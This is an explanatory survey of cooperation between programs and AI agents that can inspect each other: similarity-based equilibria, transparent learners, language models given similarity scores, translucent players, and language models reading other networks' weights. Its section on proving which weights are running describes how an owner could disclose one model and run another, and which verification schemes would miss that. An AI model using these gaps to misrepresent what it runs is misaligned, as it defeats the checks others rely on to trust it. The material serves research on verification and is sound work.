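These strategies are also among the strongest. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 272 strategies, two neural networks trained by an evolutionary algorithm came fourth and fifth. A player who wants to win may therefore prefer a strategy that others can't easily read, but opponents who read the code before playing might then not cooperate.

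The problem is greater when a program calls a language model. Glass suggests that a practical entrant in a program game today would send the opponent's source code to an AI agent and act on its summary. The entrant's own code might then be only a few lines and a prompt, with almost everything that determines its choice inside the model. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights. The opponent could then only test the model as a black box.

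## Neural networks in place of readable programs

Two players whose programs call neural networks could disclose the weights as well as the code. Each network could then take the other's weights as input and respond to them, as FairBot responds to source code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, name three obstacles to this:

- Full transparency is rare. Agents in the real world seldom see each other's complete decision procedure.
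- There are too many equilibria, as Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows. In some games they include outcomes that are worse for everyone than ordinary play.
- At least one network has to take in a network as large as itself or larger, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

The size problem is easiest to see in a network with a separate weight for every input. To take in an opponent with n weights, it needs n weights plus at least one more number to set the point at which it cooperates. This makes it larger than its opponent, so the opponent can't take it in the same way. A transformer avoids this problem by applying the same weights to every part of its input. But a language model with 32 billion weights would still have to take in 32 billion numbers from an opponent of equal size, far more than current models accept in a prompt.

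### A single number for how different two policies are

Oesterheld and colleagues propose showing the players much less. Each player submits a policy, and before moving, each policy receives one number that measures how different the two policies are, with some random noise added. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might know that they came from the same code base.

In the simplest version, a policy is a threshold. It cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than the threshold, and otherwise defects. The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. For example, if player 1 submits a threshold of 1/2 and player 2 submits 3/4, the gap is 1/4, and each player's reported difference is 1/4 plus that player's random number.

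1. The gap between the thresholds is 1/4.
2. Player 1 cooperates if 1/4 plus the noise is at most 1/2. The noise must be at most 1/4, so the probability is 1/4.
3. Player 2 cooperates if 1/4 plus the noise is at most 3/4. The noise must be at most 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.

In this example a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are still 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Player 1 averages 2.25 and player 2 averages 1.25. Player 2 would do better by lowering its threshold to 1/2 too. The gap would then disappear, and both players would cooperate half the time and average 2.

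If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, creating a gap of 0.1, it cooperates 80% of the time, but its opponent's cooperation falls to 90% and its own average payoff drops from 3 to 2.9. Bigger changes reduce the payoff further, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

However, this depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets the usual payoff of 5, lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises the player's average payoff to 3.08. The highest threshold two players can share in equilibrium is then 2/3, at which each cooperates two-thirds of the time.

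Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, even one that takes only the values 0 and 1, a single number can support every outcome that gives both players at least their threat point. That would bring back the problem of too many equilibria, but more natural measures allow fewer. If the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies and gives little information when it is high, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. The proof covers symmetric games in which each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition if a lone defector gets 4, but not if a lone defector gets 5.

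### Training networks to cooperate with similar ones

To test the idea on neural networks, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a harder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a network must learn how to cooperate. Each move is a mathematical function. The closer a network's function is to one reference function, the more the network cooperates, and the closer it is to another, the more the network defects. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. The difference between two policies is the average distance between their outputs on random inputs, plus noise.

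When two randomly initialised networks took turns training against each other, they generally ended up defecting, with a mean payoff of about −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating only with similar policies helps against an opponent that already does the same, but a random network doesn't, so neither network would have gained by learning it first.

The researchers therefore pretrained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the network to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when the difference was large. The pretrained networks then trained against each other, and 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The mean payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

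The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but they quickly unlearned part of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Random networks are also poor substitutes for real opponents. A network that has only learned to tell copies from random networks may cooperate with a trained opponent that isn't similar enough to cooperate back.

The difference number in this experiment summarizes black-box tests, which run both policies and compare their outputs. No network reads another's weights, and the players have to trust whoever carries out the tests.

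### Learners that see each other's parameters

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, did let the players see each other's parameters, but there were only four per player. They were the probabilities that a player

- predicts the opponent's move before choosing its own,
- cooperates if it makes no prediction,
- cooperates if it predicts cooperation, and
- cooperates if it predicts defection.

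Each player has to move without a prediction in at least one of every thousand games on average. This ends the chain of mutual predictions, as it does in Oesterheld's simulating program. A formula then gives both players' chances of cooperating.

The learners repeatedly adjusted their parameters to raise their own payoffs. Those that treated the opponent as fixed learned to defect. Even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's cooperative program, their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. Cooperating unconditionally works slightly better against an opponent that nearly always copies the move it predicts, so both learners drifted toward doing so and became easy to exploit.

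Opponent-aware learners also calculate how the opponent will adjust its parameters in response to theirs. With payoffs of 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, two such learners averaged about 29.

The same foresight helped less in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. A learner can gain by committing to going straight, because an opponent that sees this will learn to swerve. But when both learners tried to outmanoeuvre each other, they sometimes both went straight and each lost 30 points.

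*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) reduces each player to a single parameter, θ. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter.

Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. Todorov and colleagues prove that two selfish learners that start near θ = 0 will move towards cooperation if γ is above

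γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. The calculation goes as follows.

1. At θ = 0, both players cooperate half the time.
2. Cooperating costs a player 2 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects, so the average cost is 1.5.
3. The opponent's cooperation is worth 3 to a player who cooperates and 4 to one who defects, so the average benefit is 3.5.
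4. If a player raises its θ slightly, its own chance of cooperating goes up a little, and the opponent's goes up by γ times as much.
5. Raising θ therefore pays if 3.5 × γ is more than 1.5, which means that γ is above 3/7.

This threshold determines only the initial direction of learning. At γ = 0.7, learners near the midpoint move towards cooperation, but full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. When both players have θ = 5, the highest value allowed, either can gain by switching to −5. The player who switches cooperates in only 18% of games while the opponent still cooperates in 82%, and the switching player's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.9. At γ = 1.5, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

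Todorov and colleagues also added a small neural network to the formula and let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other's parameters. The players reached cooperation when the coupling started at 1.5, but didn't do so reliably when all responses to the parameters started at zero.

In both models, the researchers stipulate how the parameters affect behaviour. In Hutter's game, one of the four parameters is the opponent's chance of cooperating after a predicted defection, so a player can look it up. Raising θ₁ makes player 2 cooperate more because player 2's formula contains γθ₁. Neither model requires anyone to interpret weights, which would be the hard part with a real network. The models do show how incentives would change if networks could respond to each other's weights, but the cold-start failures suggest that ordinary training might not produce that ability by itself.

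### Language models that receive similarity scores

Language models can respond to a similarity score without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, also found that recent models consistently defect in games played only once.

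| Model | Behaviour as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from some score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at a score of 80% (in 70% of games), then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

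These figures are rough, because each comes from only ten answers per score. In their written reasoning, the models mostly tried to maximise their own payoff. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they then had to assume what a dissimilar opponent would do. Most often they assumed it would defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a model that assumes this should cooperate at any score above 33%. If it instead assumes that a dissimilar opponent will do the opposite of what it does, the threshold is 71%, the same as against a predictor that copies the move it forecasts.

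The source of the score had little effect on the models' choices. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from a particular set of questions, or from coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the score was random. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified random scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated in about a quarter and two-thirds of games, respectively, when the score was 100%.

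Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the answers differed so much that models given the agreement rate nearly always defected. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning on the same test and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and cooperated more. The average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation.

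A high similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if the other player responds to scores in the same way. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini were both told that they were 100% similar, Gemini would cooperate and GPT would defect. Agents might also learn how similar they are from experience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops an equilibrium theory for agents that reason this way in repeated games. However, their beliefs become accurate only in the long run, so this doesn't help in a single game.

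### Proving which weights are running

All these arrangements assume that the policy a player discloses, or submits for comparison, is the one that plays. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this for short programs, but a large language model usually runs on its owner's servers, and the owner could disclose one set of weights and run another.

One remedy is a cryptographic proof. The owner publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only one set of weights. With each answer, the owner supplies a proof that the committed weights produced it from the prompt. Others can check the proof without having the weights.

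In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built such a system for open models with about 30 billion weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. Anyone can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof also covers the random seed, so an owner can't secretly rerun the model with new seeds until it gives a convenient answer. But each proof reveals something about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model.

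Anthropic's FlashProve system keeps the weights secret. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400 billion weights at about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same prompt.

Both systems prove what an integer version of the model does, because floating-point results vary slightly with the software and with how the server groups requests. Solberg's integer version agrees with the original on the most probable next token only 86.3% of the time, so an owner has to serve the integer version for the proof to apply to the model that is running.

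Checking only a random sample of the computation takes less work. Song's method works with the floating-point model, but under its default settings an owner could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks random paths through the network from output to input, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Its guarantee covers only substituted models that behave very differently from the original, so it might not cover a copy altered only to defect in this one game.

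Such a proof can also be produced only after the model has answered, while the opponent needs assurance before choosing. The players could agree that a move counts only if it comes with a valid proof. This would be practical for a single game with a one-word answer, but a busy service that proved every reply would need dozens of times as much computing.

Hardware attestation requires much less computation. The processor runs the software in encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and signs a record of what was loaded at launch. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that calculates a fingerprint of the weights it loads and adds that fingerprint to the signed evidence. Outsiders can inspect the server's code, so they can trust the fingerprint without seeing the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes similar evidence so that users can confirm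 they are talking to a model that an auditor has tested.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that running a model with confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21–30% longer on an older H100. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the security worked. As Song points out, attestation requires trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware, and in the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

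An opponent who knows which weights are running can simulate the model if the weights are public and the owner has also committed to the prompt and the random seed. If the weights are secret, a fingerprint of them identifies the model but can't be used to predict what it will do, so the opponent still needs black-box tests or the word of an auditor.

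## Players whose intentions are partly visible

An opponent who cannot read or run a player's code may still notice signs of what the player intends. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls players translucent if they believe that other players may detect a change of plan before anyone acts.

In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r, and the firm being sued loses a large amount p. Whatever the other firm does, each firm gains r by suing, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and it believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. If the other firm would otherwise hold back, suing is worth r − εp on average. With a gain of $1 million, a loss of $20 million and a 10% chance of a leak, a firm that sues loses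 $1 million on average, so neither firm sues.

Even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because the plan leaks before the other firm acts and so can affect what that firm does.

### Counterfactual beliefs

In standard game theory, we check whether a player could do better by switching to another action while the other players' actions stay fixed. Halpern and Pass instead give each player counterfactual beliefs about what the others would do if that player switched. An action is rational if the player expects it to do at least as well as any alternative, taking into account how the player thinks the others would respond to the switch. If the player thinks nobody would respond, this is the standard definition, and only defection is rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

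Halpern and Pass then ask what players might do if we know nothing about their counterfactual beliefs except that everyone is rational, each player believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched actions, and so on. They prove that the possible actions are those that survive repeated removal of "minimax dominated" actions, whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative.

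In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating yields at most 3 and defecting yields at least 1, so the theory does not rule out cooperation. It does not rule out defection either, so it cannot predict which move a player will make. The theory is more informative in some other games. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 3, both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5.

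1. Naming 1 pays exactly 1, while naming 2 or 3 pays at least 1.5, so 1 is out.
2. With 1 gone, naming 2 pays at most 2, while naming 3 pays at least 2.5, so 2 is out.
3. Both players name 3.

A translucent player needs only a belief about what would happen if it switched strategies, and it doesn't have to predict the other players correctly. *Program Equilibrium*, by contrast, assumes that everyone knows everyone's program, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) assumes that players predict each other perfectly.

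### How visible a defector has to be

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) work out how strong that belief must be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit, b. The player intends to cooperate and believes that the partner will cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that the partner would notice a switch to defection with probability α, and would then defect too.

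1. A player who cooperates pays c and receives b with probability β, so cooperating is worth βb − c.
2. A player who defects pays nothing. The partner still cooperates only if she was going to and doesn't notice the switch, which has probability (1 − α)β. Defecting is therefore worth (1 − α)βb.
3. Cooperating is at least as good when βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb ≥ c.

Defecting lowers the partner's chance of cooperating by αβ, so a player should cooperate only if the expected benefit lost by defecting is at least as large as the cost saved. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.8, α must be at least 1/2.4, or about 0.42. At α = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.2. If β is below 1/3, even a perfectly visible player should defect, because the partner probably won't cooperate anyway.

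With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the same β, the player needs an α of at least 0.56.

The model leaves out false alarms. If the partner also "notices" a defection in a fraction φ of the cases where the player is cooperating, the condition becomes (α − φ)βb ≥ c. A false-alarm rate of 10% then raises the required α in the first example from 0.42 to 0.52. A partner who suspects everyone catches every defector but gives nobody a reason to cooperate, much like the predictor in Newcomb's problem that always forecasts two-boxing. The similarity scores that help neural networks cooperate also depend on how different cooperators and defectors look to the partner.

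### Cooperation in four games

Capraro and Halpern use the model to explain why people cooperate in experiments where a selfish player would not. They list six regularities from four games.

| Game | Cooperating means | People cooperate more when |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Paying c to give the partner b | b is higher; c is lower |
| Traveler's Dilemma: two travellers claim for identical damaged luggage, and both get the lower claim, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus an equal penalty for the higher | Claiming the maximum | The bonus and penalty are smaller |
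| Public goods game: each of N players has a dollar, and every dollar put into a pool pays each player ρ, which is less than a dollar | Contributing the whole dollar | ρ is higher; there are more players |
| Bertrand competition: N firms name a price, and the cheapest makes the sale | Charging the maximum | There are fewer firms; the minimum price is lower |

In the public goods game, a player cooperates if αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. The right side is what the player saves by keeping the dollar, and the left side is what the player loses when others notice and stop contributing. With ρ = 0.4, α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, a player does better by contributing in groups of 11 or more, so the model explains why larger groups cooperate more.

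In the Traveler's Dilemma, the model makes a high claim rational only if the bonus is below a certain limit. If claims can range from $2 to $100 and α and β are both 1/2, claiming $100 is rational with a bonus of up to about $65. The formula that Capraro and Halpern give for α below 1/2 sets the limit too high. At α = 0 with a $50 bonus, it can count claiming $100 as rational against a partner who will almost certainly claim $100, although claiming $99 would bring in $149. The correct limit is lower, but the model still fits the experiments because a limit remains.

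The fit is weaker in Bertrand competition. Suppose prices run from $10 to $100, α is 0.45 and β is 0.8. Against one rival, a firm expects $40 from charging $100 and $43.56 from charging $99, so it should undercut. Against two rivals, it expects $21.33 from charging $100 and $19.17 from charging $99, because both rivals would have to miss the change of plan. Adding the second rival therefore makes cooperation rational. The model implies that cooperation eventually fails as firms are added, but not that each extra firm makes it less likely.

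These predictions cover only the direction of each effect, and they assume that α and β vary widely from person to person. Capraro and Halpern show that several rival theories each miss at least one regularity. For example, quantal response equilibrium, in which players make random errors, never predicts more than 50% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet experimenters have seen nearly 80% when b was ten times c. But a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off, predicts all six regularities without assuming translucency.

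Later data don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) found in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as they raised the payoff from mutual cooperation, and both explanations predict a rise.

An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky may be stronger evidence. About 63% of participants defected when they didn't know their partner's choice, and 90% did when they knew it. A translucent player has no reason to cooperate once the partner's choice is fixed, because the partner can no longer react, whereas someone who just wants to raise the total payoff has as much reason to cooperate as before.

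### Buying the information

*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games in which one player can pay, before play starts, for a noisy report on the other's plan. In games with two actions each, the price affects whether the player buys a report but not which one. The buyer acts on the report as if it were certain, even though it is sometimes wrong, because a report that wouldn't change the buyer's action isn't worth paying for.

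One of Solan and Yariv's examples is the chain-store game, in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and the established firm decides whether to fight or accommodate. Once the newcomer is in, fighting costs the firm more than accommodating, so standard theory predicts that it will accommodate. But a firm committed to fighting can scare off a newcomer who finds out. In an earlier version of the paper (1998), they concluded that if spying is cheap enough, some established firms will fight and others will accommodate, because nobody would pay to learn a firm's plan if every firm had the same one.

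Capraro and Halpern point out that their own model differs because its players get the information free, any player's intentions may be visible, and no player makes a spying move, since the whole effect comes from counterfactual beliefs. Halpern and Pass had considered adding leaks to the game as explicit moves, but they would have had to specify the probability of every leak, then how players respond to leaks about the other side's responses, and so on without end.

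A player can also gain from an opponent's spying. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (2014) studies an established firm that can tamper with the signal a newcomer gets by spying on it. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the established firm benefits from it, and benefits more as the accuracy increases.

### Gauthier and Frank on visible dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier had already used the word "translucent" in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares straightforward maximisers, who always take the action with the highest payoff, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people who seem to be constrained maximisers too. Straightforward maximisers would do better if nobody could detect dispositions, but constrained maximisers would do better if everybody could, because only they would find partners. Gauthier thinks real people are translucent, meaning that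 others can judge their dispositions with some accuracy but not with certainty.

The accuracy this requires can again be calculated. Suppose that half the population is constrained. Two constrained players recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward player fools a constrained one with probability q. All other meetings end in mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained player averages 1 + p − q/2 and a straightforward one averages 1 + 2q. The constrained player does better if p is more than 2.5 times q. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the averages are 1.7 and 1.4.

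Gauthier's players choose a disposition once and then act on it, as a person might develop a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast. Capraro and Halpern's players instead choose a single act.

The economist Robert Frank suggested that people might see each other's dispositions through emotional expressions. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) explains his idea that emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous at their own expense and also produce expressions that are hard to fake, so generous people can find each other.

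### Predicting a partner after a conversation

Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The evolution of one-shot cooperation* (1993). Ninety-nine people talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others. They could make promises but had no way to enforce them. Each person then predicted what the other two would do, which gave 198 predictions.

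About 74% of the choices were to cooperate and 26% were to defect. People were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection, so their predictions contained some information. But they were right only about 76% of the time overall, hardly better than the 74% from always predicting cooperation.

These figures imply that people expected cooperation from about 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors. Suppose that a partner cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate. A player who chooses to cooperate then raises the chance that his partner cooperates by 29 percentage points, which outweighs c only if b is at least 3.4 times c. In the experiment, b was only twice c, so on these numbers visibility alone wouldn't have made cooperation worthwhile.

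Later studies suggest that the ability is real but modest. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined this experiment with five others. The odds that a guesser predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a cooperator as for a defector (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). For example, guessers who expect cooperation from 60% of defectors would expect it from about 77% of cooperators. One of the six studies found no such ability. The analysis left out people who had openly promised to defect, whose partners always predicted them correctly.

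Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before they heard about the game they would play. Their guesses about how the others had played towards them were right 109 times out of 206, compared with 108 expected by chance. Always guessing "cooperate" would have been right 136 times. In 87% of cases, students expected a partner to make the same choice as they had.

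One likely reason for the difference is that nobody in the second experiment had yet formed a plan that others could detect. In the first, people could also ask each other for promises and judge whether the promises were sincere. Manson and colleagues describe that as detecting liars, which is a different task from detecting defectors.

### False beliefs and faked signals

In most of the experiments Capraro and Halpern want to explain, strangers play anonymously over computers, so the true α is zero. They concede that a belief in being visible is "arguably inappropriate" there, but reply that people form the belief in everyday life, where it is often true, and bring it into the laboratory. They cite research by Gilovich and others which found that people overestimate how well others can read them, and that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Pictures of watching eyes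 also seem to make people more generous.

This may explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't give them a good reason to. Someone who learned that nobody could see the switch would do better by defecting. Experience may not correct the mistake, because people who always cooperate never find out what would happen if they switched. In a longer version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2018) define a "translucent equilibrium", in which players must be right about how often others cooperate but not about what would happen if they switched. With software, someone could measure α directly by giving an inspector programs that defect and counting how many it catches.

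Faking is a more serious problem for Gauthier and Frank, whose arguments depend on accurate signals. A defector who looks like a cooperator gets the highest payoff. Frank answers that the expressions are hard to fake, but Manson and colleagues object that any mutation that let defectors produce them easily would spread.

Observers can become more careful in response. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* cites Frank's argument that people will evolve to scrutinise others more closely when cheats do more harm, and adds that the rewards of cheating should likewise favour better manipulation. Manson and colleagues allow that such an arms race could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. The six experiments that Sparks and colleagues combined are consistent with this, since would-be defectors had good reason to hide their plans and partners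 still predicted their choices slightly better than chance.

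## Language models that read another network's weights

When a player publishes its neural network's weights, an opponent still has to interpret thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model can partly interpret the weights of small networks. The MIT researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each network's weights as text and asked which game the network had learned to play. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the networks, but it named the right game for all four tested.

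### What Astra had to work with

The four networks play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Each network has 17,253 weights. Five inputs for each cell indicate whether it holds the agent, a moving object, a reward or an obstacle, and what it held in the previous frame. These 500 inputs feed 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the weights each correspond to a known cell and kind of object.

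The prompt explained the inputs but didn't list any candidate games. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that these labels reveal a lot about the game. For Breakout, which Astra named with 99% confidence, the agent's weights lay along the bottom row, so the agent had to be a paddle, and a paddle at the bottom suggests Breakout.

Naming the game was one of eight experiments, and in some of the others Astra had much more to work with than raw weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the eight experiments by what Astra could use.

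| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that fails to drive a car over a ramp | 171,664 | Raw weights and a record of one failed attempt | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play three games | About 20,000 | Rules and source code of the games | 517 points in Breakout, against 25 for a trained network |
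| Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | Python, without running the model | 6 of 6 |
| Pick the sycophantic model out of two | 270 million | Python, without running the models | 0 of 4 |
| The same | 270 million | Python and attention patterns from running the models | 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of test runs | Beat a trained network of the same size |
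| Improve a language model at maths | 800 million | Python and up to 50 batches of test runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Honnibal objects that the summary of the MIT post would lead any reader to think the maths result also came from looking at raw weights. Only the first three tasks involved reading raw numbers without using Python or running the network. Every experiment on a language model used Python, which let Astra work much as a human researcher would. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the maths edit amounts to activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations in a fixed direction.

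The evidence that Astra can tell what a trained network does from its raw weights therefore comes mainly from the first two tasks, in which it gave seven correct answers in total. Maier also notes that the image generators' output weights are already close to pictures of the shapes. Astra drew the shapes as outlines, but the generators draw them filled in.

### The Turing Institute replication

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain spent three days repeating and extending this work for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They showed each of the four game networks three times to Astra and three times to Claude Opus 5.5. Each model named the game correctly all 12 times.

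The team then shuffled the numbers within each layer and asked again. Both models did no better than chance. Shuffling doesn't change the description of the inputs, the size of the network or the range of the numbers, so a model guessing from those would have done just as well as before. Goworek and colleagues describe shuffling as the MIT group's own control, although Subham Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists no controls for the original study. Either way, the replication rules out a guess based on the prompt alone. Astra also doesn't appear to have secretly used tools. Maier reports that an audit of all 1,125 model turns in the MIT logs found none beyond those that each experiment allowed.

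A single correct answer is little evidence that a model can read weights, as results from weaker models show. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a small open model gave the right answer for three of the games, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right only 38% of the time over 132 attempts, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. Another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

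### A picture of the board

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a person could name most of these games too. Three lines of Python can calculate how strongly the first layer responds to each input. For each input, the code squares the 32 outgoing weights, adds the squares and takes the square root. With only three weights, an input with weights of 0.6, −0.8 and 0 would score 1, while one with weights of 0.05, 0.02 and −0.04 would score about 0.07.

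A heatmap of these scores looks like the game board. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom row, and Pac-Man's corridors form a maze. Goworek and colleagues explain that training doesn't adjust the weights of an input that is never active, so large weights mark the cells where each kind of object appeared. Goedecke accepts that doing this arithmetic without Python is superhuman, but only as a feat of mental arithmetic.

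The shuffling control doesn't address this objection, because shuffling the weights also destroys the heatmap. To test whether Astra reads more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the MIT study and asked Astra about each three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole: the player walks to moles in nine holes and hits them with the "do nothing" action | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the name of the game | How to hit a mole (Astra thought that stepping on it was enough) |
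| Reverse Space Invaders: the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets | The target on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and the fact that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards (Astra called the game Frogger every time) |
| A shooter: the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets | The layout and, in one run of three, the firing | That missed shots wrap around the board and, in two runs, the firing |

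Astra was certainly reading the weights. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. In the shooter game, it once inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because they had strong weights but the player never left its row. But it usually identified where things were without working out what the actions did.

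A heatmap shows the size of a weight but not its sign, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to predict a choice. The one-line Prisoner's Dilemma player that copies its opponent's last move differs from the one that does the opposite only in the signs of w and b, so the two would look identical in a heatmap.

### Simulation by hand

Naming a game is a weak test, because a model can recognise the game without knowing any of the network's moves. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) asked a language model for the moves themselves. The networks play repeated games in which each player chooses between two moves every round, and some use strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each network has 1,218 weights and 32 hidden units that carry information from one round to the next. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-sized open model, received the weights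 as text and had to answer in one reply without tools.

| Task | Successful replies |
|---|---|
| Give the network's move after each of 15 histories | 34 of 36 |
| Recover the network's whole strategy | 62 of 66 |
| Repair a network after someone has altered one of its outputs | 4 of 18 |
| Find the shortest history after which the altered network plays wrongly | 5 of 18 |

The 15 histories are all possible sequences of up to three opponent moves. Guessing would get all 15 right once in 32,768 replies. In both failed replies, the model gave the right moves but shifted them by one place.

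For the second task, the model had to describe the strategy as a state machine, a list of states with a move for each and rules for changing state. Crayton counted an answer as correct if it matched the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. Of the 62 correct answers, 61 were the intended strategy itself, apart from how the model numbered the states.

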